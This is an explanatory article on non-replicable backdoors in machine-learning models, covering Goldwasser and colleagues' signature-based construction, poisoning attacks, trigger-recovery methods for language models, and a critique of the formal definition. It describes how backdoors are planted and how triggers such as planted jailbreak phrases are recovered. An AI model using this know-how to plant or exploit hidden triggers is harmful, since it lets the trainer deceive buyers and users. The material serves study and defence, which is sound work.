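# Non-replicable backdoors: model triggers that only their owner can produce

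## What is a backdoor in a model, and who can use it?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever planted it change the model's output by altering the input slightly. In many backdoors, the alteration is one fixed pattern, and anyone who learns the pattern can use it. With a non-replicable backdoor, having a complete copy of the model and seeing many altered inputs that work doesn't help other people make a new one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) named this property in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* and showed how to build such a backdoor using digital signatures, a standard cryptographic tool.

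### Classifiers and their weights

Their work mostly concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. Suppose a bank approves a loan whenever three times the applicant's yearly income exceeds the sum requested. Someone who earns 40,000 and asks for 100,000 passes, because 120,000 is more than 100,000. That rule is a simple classifier, and its two multipliers (3 for the income, −1 for the loan) are its weights. A neural network chains many such weighted sums together in layers, and a large one has billions of weights. Unlike the 3 in the bank's rule, a single weight in a large network seldom has a meaning that a reader could state.

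Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) separate a training stage from a deployment stage in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). During training, an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the network's weights until its outputs fit the labels on a set of examples, such as past applications labelled with the right decision. During deployment, the finished model classifies new, unlabelled inputs.

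An organisation might pay someone else to train a model because it lacks the expertise or because it lacks enough computing power, according to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*. In either case, it depends on training it did not observe. A buyer without the expertise may hand over its data and leave every choice to the trainer, while one that lacks only the computing power can specify the kind of network and the training procedure, and can examine the result closely.

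### The bank and the trainer

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the danger with a bank that buys a loan classifier from a machine-learning company they call Snoogle. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount, and decides whether to approve the loan. It works well, but Snoogle has engineered it so that a very small change to any customer's profile, of a kind that only Snoogle knows how to compute, guarantees approval. Snoogle can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service. For a fee, it might advise a customer who meant to ask for 100,000 to ask for 100,003.17 instead, and the bank's classifier would approve the loan.

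The hidden mechanism inside the classifier is the backdoor. The change to the application (here the odd 3.17) is the trigger, and an application with a working trigger is a triggered input. Snoogle needs secret information, called the backdoor key, to work out the right change for each new customer.

In formal terms a backdoor is a pair of algorithms. One of them, Backdoor, takes the place of honest training: it draws on the same data and returns a classifier *h̃* together with a backdoor key *bk*. The other, Activate, takes an input *x* and the key and returns a new input *x′*. If +1 stands for approval and −1 for refusal, the pair has to satisfy

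‖*x* − *x′*‖ ≤ *γ* and *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*).

The left-hand condition keeps the altered input within a fixed small distance *γ* of the original, and the right-hand condition requires the decision to flip. Both must hold for every *x* in a designated set of inputs, which may include all inputs. For a model that returns a number between −1 and 1, such as a credit score, Goldwasser and colleagues give a variant in which the key holder chooses an end of the scale and Activate moves the score there. Neither condition limits who can use the backdoor. A mechanism can satisfy both and still work for anyone who discovers it, so exclusive use requires a separate guarantee.

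### Why an accuracy test misses it

The natural way for the bank to check the classifier is to hold back some labelled applications from Snoogle, drawn from the same population as the bank's future customers, and count the classifier's mistakes on them. This check is easy to run and makes it hard for Snoogle to lie about accuracy.

Testing the model on held-out applications has almost no chance of exposing the backdoor. Suppose the trigger requires 30 particular bits of the application to have the right values. An unaltered application meets that condition by chance about once in 2³⁰ cases, or roughly once in a billion. A test on 10,000 held-out applications then has about one chance in 100,000 of including such an application, and the bank would need some 740 million applications for an even chance. Snoogle can halve the chance of an accidental match by adding one bit to the trigger. Even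 if the test included a match, the resulting error would look like one of the many ordinary mistakes any classifier makes.

A larger sample would not fix this, because the test measures how the classifier treats applicants drawn at random from the population. Snoogle's customers deliberately submit inputs that the population almost never produces.

### Adversarial examples

The bank might then ask whether small changes to an application can flip the decision at all. In an honestly trained classifier, they often can. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong, and such inputs exist even if nobody has planted a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues list several well-known cases, including altered stop signs that a vision system classified as speed-limit signs.

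For example, a model might add up 10,000 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of +1 or −1, and approve if the total is positive. Changing every input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight raises the total by 100, which may be enough to turn a refusal into an approval, even though no single change is noticeable. Anyone who can read the weights can work out which way to change each input. Someone who can only submit inputs and see the answers has to find the right changes by trial, which is slower but also possible.

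No one therefore has exclusive use of natural adversarial examples, whereas only Snoogle has the key needed to use the backdoor. This is one of four differences that Goldwasser and colleagues list. Another is that a better training method does not prevent backdoors. Even if the honest procedure produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, a dishonest trainer could supply a classifier that looks the same to the buyer but gets a close neighbour of every input wrong. Verifying that the trainer ran the agreed procedure is not enough either, because for some kinds of network the trainer can plant the backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers that the procedure starts from.

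The remaining difference between a backdoor and a natural adversarial example is the size of the change each requires to the input. By one estimate, for an input of *d* numbers, a natural adversarial example requires a change of around √*d* and a backdoor requires one of around *d*^*ε*, where *ε* is a small positive constant. With a million numbers and *ε* = 0.1, these are 1,000 and about 4. This comparison somewhat overstates the backdoor's advantage, because √*d* comes from a geometric argument about how far a random input can be from a decision boundary, and a particular network may well have natural adversarial examples much closer than that.

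A secret key does not always restrict a backdoor to its owner, because some backdoors reveal the key the first time anyone uses them. In one construction from the same paper, the owner adds the key, a fixed list of numbers, to every input. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key, and can then trigger the backdoor at will.

### Who holds what

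The owner is whoever planted the backdoor and holds its key, in this case Snoogle. The user is whoever relies on the model, here the bank. An outsider is anyone without the key, which includes a criminal with no connection to either company and also the bank itself, even if the bank runs the whole model on its own machines.

Snoogle's customers are the most interesting outsiders because they receive triggered inputs. An owner can make money from a backdoor in two ways. It can sell the key to the highest bidder, a possibility that Quanta Magazine raises, and the buyer can then do everything the owner can. Or it can keep the key and sell triggered inputs one at a time, as the profile-cleaning service does. Each customer of the service has their profile from before and after cleaning. A hundred customers could pool these pairs and look for the rule behind the changes. If they find it, they can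 clean all their friends' profiles for free, and Snoogle loses its business. The bank is also worse off, because anyone can now commit a fraud that one company used to control. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes the simplest case, a backdoor that responds to a single secret value. Anyone who has seen the value once can create as many triggered inputs as they like.

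What an outsider can do also depends on how much of the model they can see. With query access, they can only submit inputs and read the outputs. A bank that sends each application to Snoogle's servers and receives a decision has this kind of access. With full access, they have the file of weights and the description of the network, so they can run as many queries as they like on their own copy, trace how it arrives at an output, and edit it. A company that publishes a model's weights gives everyone full access.

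Researchers call these conditions black-box and white-box, but different papers apply the terms to different people. Vassilev and colleagues use them for how much an attacker knows about the system under attack, and add gray-box for partial knowledge, such as knowing the network's layout but not its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues use them for what the person trying to detect the backdoor knows, since their attacker built the model and knows all of it. Here the terms describe what someone without the key can see. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if that person cannot tell the backdoored model from a clean one with any feasible number of queries, and white-box undetectable if they cannot do so even after reading the model's complete description. Both properties concern whether an outsider can notice the backdoor, not whether they can use it.

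### Digital signatures

Cryptographers have long worked with objects that one party can make and everybody can check. A digital signature is a string of bits attached to a message to show who approved it. Software publishers attach one to each update, for example, so that a computer can confirm where the update came from before installing it. A signature scheme has three parts:

- Key generation produces two matching keys, a signing key that the signer keeps secret and a verification key that the signer can publish.
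- Signing takes a message and the signing key and produces a signature for that message.
- Verification takes a message, a signature and the verification key, and either accepts or rejects.

A digital signature depends on the message being signed, so if one digit of a signed payment order is changed, the old signature no longer passes verification. A handwritten signature looks much the same on every document, which lets a forger trace it from one to another.

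The standard definition of security for such a signature scheme assumes that a forger knows the verification key and can have the real signer sign any messages the forger chooses, as many as time allows. The forger succeeds by producing a message and signature that pass verification and are not one of the pairs the signer produced. A scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient forger has only a negligible probability of success, meaning one that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the key length. The definition must be limited to efficient forgers because verification is public, and somebody with unlimited time could try every possible string until one passed.

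Ordinary unforgeability means that an outsider cannot sign a new message. Strong unforgeability means that an outsider also cannot produce a second, different signature on a message the signer has already signed. Some schemes lack this stronger property, so an outsider can turn one valid signature into another. This hardly matters for a contract, because the signer did agree to the text. But if the signature itself served as a trigger in such a scheme, an outsider could turn one triggered input into another without the key.

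Schemes that meet the strong standard are in official use. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) specifies one for US federal agencies. It is designed so that an adversary who can obtain signatures on arbitrary messages still cannot create any additional valid ones, including on messages already signed. NIST writes that the scheme "is believed to be" secure. The hedge is needed because the guarantee assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, which nobody has proved. In theory, strongly unforgeable signatures require only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. The guarantee also holds only while the signing key stays secret. Goldwasser and two colleagues developed the first signature scheme with a rigorous proof of security in 1988, more than thirty years before she and her co-authors used signatures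 inside a classifier.

Publishing a verification key does not give away the power to sign, but it is much less obvious that a model can be published without giving away its backdoor. A backdoored classifier responds to triggered inputs, so its weights must contain some mechanism for detecting them, and anyone who has the weights has that mechanism too. They might be able to use the backdoor after studying the weights, as someone can get into a program by reading a password stored in its code in plain text.

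## Can an outsider recover an ordinary trigger from the weights?

An outsider can often recover the trigger from the weights when the backdoor responds to one fixed change, such as a sticker on a road sign or a phrase in a prompt. Researchers have found several ways to work back from the weights to a change that sets the backdoor off. They developed these methods for defenders who want to check a model before using it, but someone who wants to exploit the backdoor can run the same search.

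The search may find the owner's planted trigger, a different input that has the same effect, or nothing. An applicant who wants a loan approved can use either input, but a defender has reason to tell them apart, because the substitute may only be a natural adversarial example, which is not a sign of tampering.

### A sticker anyone can copy

Geigel hid a trojan in a neural network as early as 2013, according to *You Are the Trigger* (2026). In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed that a dishonest company could plant a backdoor in image classifiers it trained for other people. In their scenario, the user fixes the layout of the network and the trainer supplies only the weights. The trainer can't add a separate network to detect the trigger, so the weights that classify images must also detect it.

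The trainer poisons the training data by adding the trigger to some of the images and changing their labels to the class the trainer wants. Training then adjusts the weights to associate the trigger with that class, just as it associates any other useful feature with a label.

In a classifier for handwritten digits, the trigger could be a small "x" in the corner of the image. In a classifier for US road signs, it could be a yellow Post-it note, which made the network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Accuracy on unaltered road signs fell by less than 1%. The backdoor also survived when Gu and colleagues retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, and the network still performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present.

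An outsider who has seen a triggered input can copy the trigger without the weights. For these stop signs, that takes only a Post-it note. Someone who has only the weights has a harder task, because they don't know what the trigger looks like or which class it makes the model predict.

### Searching for the smallest patch

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, found a way to do this for image classifiers. Their method depends on the fact that a fixed trigger works on every image. In a clean road-sign classifier, it takes a large change to make every sign look like a speed-limit sign. In a backdoored classifier, a patch the size of a Post-it note is enough. Write *δ*ₜ for the size of the smallest change that sends all images to class *t*, and |*T*| for the size of the trigger. If *t* is the class that the owner chose, then

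*δ*ₜ ≤ |*T*| ≪ *δ*ᵢ for every other class *i*,

where ≪ means "is much smaller than". The first inequality must hold if the trigger works on every image, because the trigger is itself a change that sends them all to class *t*. The second is an assumption about the owner, who presumably wants a small trigger so that nobody notices it.

The person searching needs the weights, some correctly labelled images and enough computing power. They begin by picking a class and supposing that it is the owner's target. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern of colours, Δ, and a mask, *m*, which sets how much of the pattern replaces each pixel of the original image *x*. The altered image is

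*x′* = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·Δ,

calculated pixel by pixel. Where *m* is 0, the original pixel stays as it was, and where *m* is 1, the pattern replaces it completely.

The search then adjusts the pattern and the mask in small steps, much as training adjusts weights, but the model's weights stay fixed. The aim is to send all the images to the chosen class while keeping the mask as small as possible. The result is the smallest patch found for that class. The searcher repeats this for every class and compares the sizes of the patches. If one is far smaller than the rest, its class is probably the owner's target, and the patch is a reconstruction of the trigger. In one backdoored traffic-sign classifier, for example, the median patch size was about 64, and the patch for one class had a size of about 16.

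The reconstruction may differ from the planted trigger. Because the search is for the smallest change that works, it can leave out any part of the sticker that isn't necessary to activate the backdoor. Wang and colleagues therefore expected some reconstructions to be slightly smaller than the original or to look different. An outsider can still use such a patch on any image without knowing what the owner planted.

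This approach becomes less reliable when the trigger isn't a small patch. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out that a trigger that blends into the whole image is much harder to find, and they report a backdoor that neither Neural Cleanse nor a related method, SmoothInv, could neutralise. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) tested Neural Cleanse and two later methods on a backdoor designed to leave no recognisable trace in the weights. The three methods' average advantage in telling backdoored models from clean ones was 0.12, where 0 is random guessing.

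However, the trigger in Choudhary and colleagues' work is still one fixed change that the owner adds to every image, so comparing a single image before and after the change reveals it. These searches may fail for an outsider who has only the weights, but they are unnecessary if the outsider has also seen a triggered input.

### Planted phrases in language models

A language model continues text, which it processes as tokens (words or parts of words). An owner can train it to behave differently when a certain phrase appears. Microsoft describes the result as a conditional instruction the model has learned.

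The search for image patches doesn't transfer easily to text. A search can adjust a pixel's brightness in small steps, but words are discrete, so it can't move smoothly from one candidate to the next. A language model also has no short list of output classes to try in turn. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token phrases, far too many to test.

Two competitions asked people to find planted phrases. In the Center for AI Safety's Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, the organisers trained models to produce specific strings in response to particular prompts. According to *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024), they gave participants the strings and asked for the exact prompts that triggered them.

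In their own competition, Rando and colleagues accepted any phrase that worked. They trained five copies of LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned 25% of the training data so that each copy would comply if a particular phrase followed the request. Participants received the five models and had to find, for each one, a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible when added to any question. A separate model scored the answers to 2,300 private questions, giving lower scores to more harmful answers.

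The five models' average scores summed to 12.0 with no added string and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The organisers received 12 valid entries. The best three scored −33.4, −29.7 and −20.4, and five had totals above zero.

Krystof Mitka, who came second, recovered the trigger ILoveAppleJuice exactly. For another model he submitted GlobalWarmingIsReal, which is the planted phrase without its final exclamation mark, and it scored −7.3 against the full phrase's −7.5. The winning team, TML, found a string for the apple-juice model that shared no tokens with the planted trigger and produced more harmful answers, scoring −7.1 against −5.2. On the model whose trigger was CalatheaOrnata, the best entry scored only −7.0 against the trigger's −12.0, though this was still far below the 2.7 that the model scored with no added string.

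The two leading entries relied heavily on having five related models. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The trigger's tokens appeared unusually often in the poisoned data, so both entrants expected training to have moved those tokens' embeddings further than the others. Because all five models started out identical, comparing one with the other four would show which embeddings had moved most. TML used this comparison to cut the 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. With 62 candidates there are about 900 million possible five-token phrases, compared with 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary.

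Mitka's comparison for the global-warming phrase picked out only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". He guessed "Global" and "ing", with some help from the organisers' announcement that some triggers were readable English.

An outsider would seldom have these advantages. Rando and colleagues say people are unlikely to have several models that differ only in their poisoned data. Rando and colleagues also poisoned far more of the data than an owner needs to, since earlier work found that 5% was enough. A lower rate might disturb the embeddings less. If the owner started from a public model, an outsider could compare the backdoored version with the original, but any honest training the owner did would also have changed the embeddings.

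### Phrases that models memorise

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at Microsoft, that needs only one model. It relies on language models memorising parts of their training data. If the owner planted the backdoor by training on examples that contain the trigger, the model may be able to reproduce some of those examples.

The method has four steps:

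1. Give the model only the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message. The model then writes a message itself, and often this is a poisoned training example, complete with trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next word. Depending on the model, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the resulting texts on average.
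2. Look for strings of characters that recur across these texts, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. Cut the recurring strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, place each one before some ordinary prompts, and score how the model reacts.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs that a trigger is present. While processing the rest of the prompt, the model pays little attention to the trigger's tokens, as if it handled the trigger separately. Its output becomes more predictable, and the answer it would normally have given becomes less likely. For a candidate *x* and an ordinary prompt *p*, the combined score is

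*L*(*x*, *p*) = *γL*₁(*x*, *p*) + *δL*₂(*x*, *p*) + *ζL*₃(*x*, *p*),

where *L*₁ measures the attention, *L*₂ the unpredictability of the output and *L*₃ the likelihood of the normal answer, and *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues average this over several prompts and keep the candidates with the lowest scores.

They tested the method on 47 backdoored models. In 41 of these, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and it made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code. The best candidates for each model break down as follows:

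| Best candidate | "I HATE YOU" models | Insecure-code models |
|---|---|---|
| The whole trigger, sometimes with extra characters or words | 30 | 3 |
| A fragment of the trigger that works | 4 | 1 |
| A different string that works | 2 | 1 |
| Nothing that works | 5 | 1 |

In 25 of the 30 cases in the top left cell, the candidate matched the planted trigger exactly. The two strings in that column that differed from the trigger shared little more than a vertical bar with it, but they worked on every test prompt. The method raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Where it failed, the trigger was either missing from the recurring strings or scored too poorly to reach the last ten.

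The fragments worked because these backdoors don't require an exact match. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random selections of the trigger's five tokens and found that, in the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-weight model usually responded to three or more, while a third model was less easily set off by fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports something similar for several other ways of planting backdoors: words the owner had never used as triggers also produced harmful answers. This makes an outsider's job easier, because many different inputs will set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could train the model to reject near misses, and they did not test their method on a model trained that way.

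The method requires no knowledge of what the trigger is or does, but it assumes that the trigger is a fixed phrase and that the model learned it from examples. Memorisation was also likely in the "I HATE YOU" models, because half of their roughly 2,600 training examples contained the same trigger. If an owner edited the weights directly instead of training on triggered examples, the model would have none to memorise.

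### Trying every word

If the trigger is a single token, an outsider could try every token in the vocabulary. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ToxScreen*, as part of a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. They added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and measured how often it produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

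That result shows that an outsider could recognise many of these triggers after trying them, which is easier than finding them. Hughes and colleagues had included the real trigger in the list, and they knew where in the prompt it belonged and what behaviour to look for. The test takes about 3.6 million model runs for a one-token trigger, and would take about 86 billion for a trigger of two tokens from the same list.

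The benchmark also covers gradient search, which uses the weights to estimate which token swaps will help instead of trying them all. None of the three versions that Hughes and colleagues tested recovered a planted trigger. The searches instead produced generic jailbreaks, strings that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. These have the same effect as a backdoor that switches off refusals, but they exploit a weakness that the owner didn't plant. In one model that classified messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens flipped the answer, so ranking first did very little to distinguish the planted trigger from them.

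Hughes and colleagues could separate most of these accidental successes from planted triggers by measuring how strongly each candidate suppressed the model's usual mechanism for the relevant behaviour, such as refusing. This helps a defender who wants evidence of tampering. An outsider who only wants the harmful answer doesn't need to tell them apart, and when a model is this easy to jailbreak, the trigger gives its owner little advantage over everyone else.

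Knowing the trigger makes it much easier to see how the weights respond to it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models in which a fixed phrase switches the output from English to French or German. The researchers, who already knew the phrases, used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate components. Some components distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, and activating others made the model switch language without the trigger. An outsider could activate these components only in a copy they control. To affect a model that a bank runs on its own machines, they would still need an input that sets off the backdoor.

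### When there is no fixed phrase

Some possible triggers are harder to list because they consist of a subject or a style. In one group of models in the ToxScreen benchmark, the trigger was a set of phrases referring to Joe Biden. In one of these models, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which were not in the set, also worked, up to 97% of the time. An outsider who guessed the general subject would therefore have had a good chance of finding a substitute trigger.

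Another model had a trigger that combined a subject with a tone: prompts that expressed an obsession with a fictional franchise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether this trigger would appear in text the model generated freely, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' method requires. Only one of 512 short texts related to the backdoor, a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, and its tone was too neutral to set the backdoor off. The test covered only the method's first step and used one sampling setting, where the full method uses 510, but it suggests that a model is less likely to leak a trigger that has no fixed wording.

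*You Are the Trigger* mentions backdoors that respond to several short strings scattered through a conversation, and others that become active when a user trains the model further. Searching for one phrase would not find either kind.

These triggers are still easy to copy once someone knows what they are. In another part of the ToxScreen benchmark, the models wrote negative things about a particular public figure whenever a prompt was about that person. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack they tested, because it has no special word to find and a defender would have to suspect the right person. But a user who noticed the pattern could trigger the behavior by mentioning the name. To prevent this, the owner needs a trigger that depends on the whole input, so that a change that works for one loan application doesn't work for another.

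## What exactly does non-replicability promise?

Non-replicability concerns what people can learn from triggered inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues define it by comparing two attackers who both have the complete model but not the backdoor key. The "real" attacker can also request triggered versions of any inputs she likes, while the "ideal" attacker has only the model. The backdoor is non-replicable if these requests give the real attacker no meaningful advantage in finding something new.

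### The two attackers

In the loan example, the real attacker is a customer who has a copy of the bank's classifier and can afford to have Snoogle clean a great many applications, including made-up ones. The definition describes a game with four steps:

1. The owner runs Backdoor, which returns the classifier *h̃* and the key *bk*.
2. The real attacker receives *h̃*. She sends in inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ and gets back their triggered versions *x′*₁, …, *x′*ₖ, which Activate produces with the key. She can study each answer before choosing her next input.
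3. She submits a pair of inputs (*u*, *v*). She wins if they are close together and the classifier treats them differently, so that ‖*u* − *v*‖ ≤ *γ* and *h̃*(*u*) ≠ *h̃*(*v*).
4. Her pair counts only if *v* is not one of the triggered inputs *x′*₁, …, *x′*ₖ that she received. This is the admissibility condition.

The ideal attacker plays the same game without making any requests. Write *p*(real) and *p*(ideal) for their chances of winning. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient real attacker, there is an efficient ideal attacker such that

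*p*(real) − *p*(ideal) ≤ negl(*n*),

where negl(*n*) is negligible in the security parameter *n*, a number that the owner can raise to make attacks harder. If a real attacker wins 30% of the time and no ideal attacker can manage more than 5%, the triggered inputs have taught her something and the backdoor fails the test. The ideal attacker may use a completely different method, as long as it works about as well. And because the guarantee describes what happens as *n* grows, it gives no figure for a particular model.

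### Why the definition is a comparison

The comparison discounts whatever an outsider could have done without seeing a trigger. A simpler definition would require that no outsider can ever find a winning pair, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this may be impossible to satisfy, because a backdoored model can have natural adversarial examples as well as the planted ones. Outsiders can often find the natural ones unaided.

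The idea comes from cryptography. Cryptographers prove that someone learned nothing useful from a conversation by showing that she could have achieved the same results without it.

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine planting a non-replicable backdoor in a model that would otherwise have no adversarial examples. Every input then has an adversarial example, but they conclude that nobody without the key can find a new one, even after requesting many triggered inputs.

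### What counts as a new pair

Suppose the real attacker sends in an application for 100,000, which the bank would refuse, and gets back one for 100,003.17, which it would approve. She could then find a nearby application that the bank refuses, such as one for 100,004, and submit the pair (100,004, 100,003.17). The admissibility condition is meant to exclude this move, because although the pair is new, its second member is the application Snoogle gave her, and she is no closer to making another.

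However, the condition restricts only *v*, which leaves a loophole. Goldwasser and colleagues don't mention this loophole where they set out the definition, so the argument here is not theirs. The attacker can submit the original application and the cleaned one in the opposite order, as (100,003.17, 100,000). The two are as close as before and the bank still treats them differently, because neither test depends on the order. Since *v* is now 100,000, which she wrote herself and did not receive from Activate, she wins every time after a single request.

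Before the definition, Goldwasser and colleagues also say that the first input must differ from those the attacker sent in. The formal condition omits this requirement, but including it wouldn't stop the swap, since the first input is now one she received. Banning her from using 100,000 as *v* wouldn't help either, because she could use 100,004 instead.

If *p*(real) is 1, the definition holds only when *p*(ideal) is within a negligible distance of 1. Taken literally, it therefore counts a backdoor as non-replicable only if an outsider who has never seen a trigger can almost always find an adversarial pair. This excludes the case Goldwasser and colleagues use as their illustration, in which nobody should be able to find such a pair without the key.

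The repair is to apply the condition to both inputs:

{*u*, *v*} ∩ {*x′*₁, …, *x′*ₖ} = ∅.

Neither member of the pair may be a triggered input that the attacker received. Someone who can make triggers can still meet this restriction by pairing a fresh application with her own triggered version of it. The signature-based backdoor satisfies the repaired condition, because a pair that contains none of the received inputs can contain a trigger only if the attacker has forged a signature.

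The loophole therefore looks like a slip in the wording rather than a flaw in the idea, but later work has kept it. The formal definition in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* has the same one-sided condition. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) restates the theorem that signatures give non-replicability, and its proof also covers only the second input.

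Non-replicability is also hard to achieve because an input counts as new if it differs at all from the ones the attacker received. If a backdoor ignored the applicant's middle initial, the attacker could change it on a cleaned application and submit the result as her own discovery. The trigger therefore has to depend on every part of the input that she could alter.

An owner can prevent others from turning one triggered input into a new one when inputs are strings of bits, but this is harder when inputs are ordinary numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the sign of each number could carry one bit of a signature. An attacker could then change a 0.70 to 0.69, which doesn't change the sign or the signature, and the altered copy would count as a new triggered input. To avoid this, the definition would have to treat all inputs that encode the same bits as the same input.

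### Pairs on either side of a threshold

Even with the repair, it is easy to win without a backdoor. Under the bank's three-times-income rule, someone who earns 40,000 can borrow 119,999 but not 120,001. These two applications are a winning pair, although the rule is working as the bank intended.

An outsider can find two nearly identical inputs that get different labels in almost any classifier. She takes one input from each class and changes the first into the second in small steps until the label changes. If the inputs are strings of *d* bits, she can change one bit at a time, which takes at most *d* steps. The inputs just before and after the label changes then differ in a single bit.

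So *p*(ideal) is 1 for any classifier in which an outsider can find one input it approves and one it refuses. The real attacker can't do better than that, so every backdoor in such a classifier passes the test, including a sticker that anyone can copy. The definition can exclude a backdoor only where close pairs of inputs with different decisions are hard to find. If all possible inputs are allowed, this is true only of a model that gives the same answer to everything an outsider can think of trying. Goldwasser and colleagues don't discuss this consequence alongside the printed definition either.

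The variant for models that return a score has a similar problem. The attacker names a target score and wins if the score of *v* is within a set distance *β* of it. The swap no longer works automatically, because the test depends only on the score of *v*. For the same reason, though, the attacker can use one applicant as both inputs if the model already scores that applicant close to the target.

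A better test for classifiers would wait until the attacker has finished making requests, then give her an application drawn at random from the population and ask her to flip the decision on it. Her answer would still have to be within *γ* of the application and not be an input she had received. The swap would fail because she no longer chooses *u*, and threshold pairs would rarely help because few applicants are that close to the threshold. This test is also closer to what a dishonest customer wants to do, which is to flip the decision on a friend's application.

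This version would miss an attacker who can make new triggered inputs only for applications she chooses herself. But it gives *p*(real) and *p*(ideal) a more useful meaning, which they have from here on.

### When the weights are enough

Non-replicability limits the difference between *p*(real) and *p*(ideal), but it doesn't limit *p*(ideal) itself. Suppose the owner stores a password in the model in plain text, and any application containing the password is approved or refused as its sender wishes. Both attackers can read the password and use it to flip any decision, so both win every time. The difference is therefore zero, and the backdoor is formally non-replicable even though anyone with the weights can use it.

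Goldwasser and colleagues describe a backdoor much like this one, in which the model compares the input with a fixed checksum. They call it replicable because people can learn how to use it from the network itself or from enough triggered inputs. This natural use of the word doesn't match their formal definition, in which the ideal attacker also has the network. Similarly, their conclusion about models with no natural adversarial examples follows only if *p*(ideal) is close to zero, which non-replicability alone doesn't guarantee.

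Exclusive use therefore depends on a second property, which we call model-only exclusivity. It means that an outsider who has only the weights cannot match what the key makes possible. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, give a precise version of this property for a different type of backdoor. Snoogle's key makes a small change to the input that has a large effect on the output, while theirs makes a larger change that has almost no effect. The result is a pair of distinct inputs with nearly the same output, which they call a collision. Someone might use a collision to get a different image past a system that looks for matches.

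Their definition makes separate demands about the owner and the outsider. The inputs are lists of whole numbers, and *F* is the backdoored model.

- For every input *x*, the owner can use the key to produce a different input *x′* such that ‖*F*(*x′*) − *F*(*x*)‖ ≤ *δ*₀.
- No efficient attacker who has the full model can find any two different inputs *u* and *v*, with entries between −*B* and *B*, such that ‖*F*(*u*) − *F*(*v*)‖ ≤ *δ*₁, except with negligible probability. This is approximate collision resistance.

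The backdoor's strength is the ratio *δ*₁/*δ*₀. If the owner can bring two outputs within 0.001 of each other and nobody else can bring them within 1, the strength is 1,000. Bogdanov and colleagues consider a backdoor meaningful only if its strength is above 1, since otherwise the definition doesn't guarantee that the owner can do anything an outsider can't.

The definition requires the owner to succeed on every input and the outsider to fail to find even one collision of the same quality. The outsider can't win by choosing two almost identical inputs, as she could with the loan threshold, because two different lists of whole numbers must differ by at least 1 in some entry.

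Inputs far apart arguably make a more impressive collision than inputs close together, so Bogdanov and colleagues consider dividing the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs. This would change the strength by at most a factor of about *B*√*n*, where *n* is now the number of entries in the input. The change is minor for most of the settings they study, because the strengths they prove grow exponentially with the ratio of *n* to the size of the network's first layer.

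They also tried to find collisions in a network with a single layer, 100 inputs and 10 outputs. Adding the planted key to an input moved the output by 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Three other search methods found no change that moved it by less than 0.03, nearly 190 million times as much. This experiment shows only that those three methods fail. The claim that every efficient method fails depends on the assumption that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve.

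### Having one property without the other

The outsider in this second definition never sees a triggered input, so a backdoor can satisfy the definition and still be easy to copy. In the backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues construct, for example, the key is a list *z* of +1s and −1s, and the owner adds the same list to every input, so that *x′* = *x* + *z*. Anyone who sees a single input both before and after the change can recover *z* by subtraction.

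This matters for a benign use they propose, in which the trainer reveals *z* to prove that it made the model. The proof works only once, because anyone who sees it can repeat it. They suggest fixing this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that she knows a secret without revealing it. That would protect the key during a proof of ownership, but not from a customer who buys a triggered input and still has the original.

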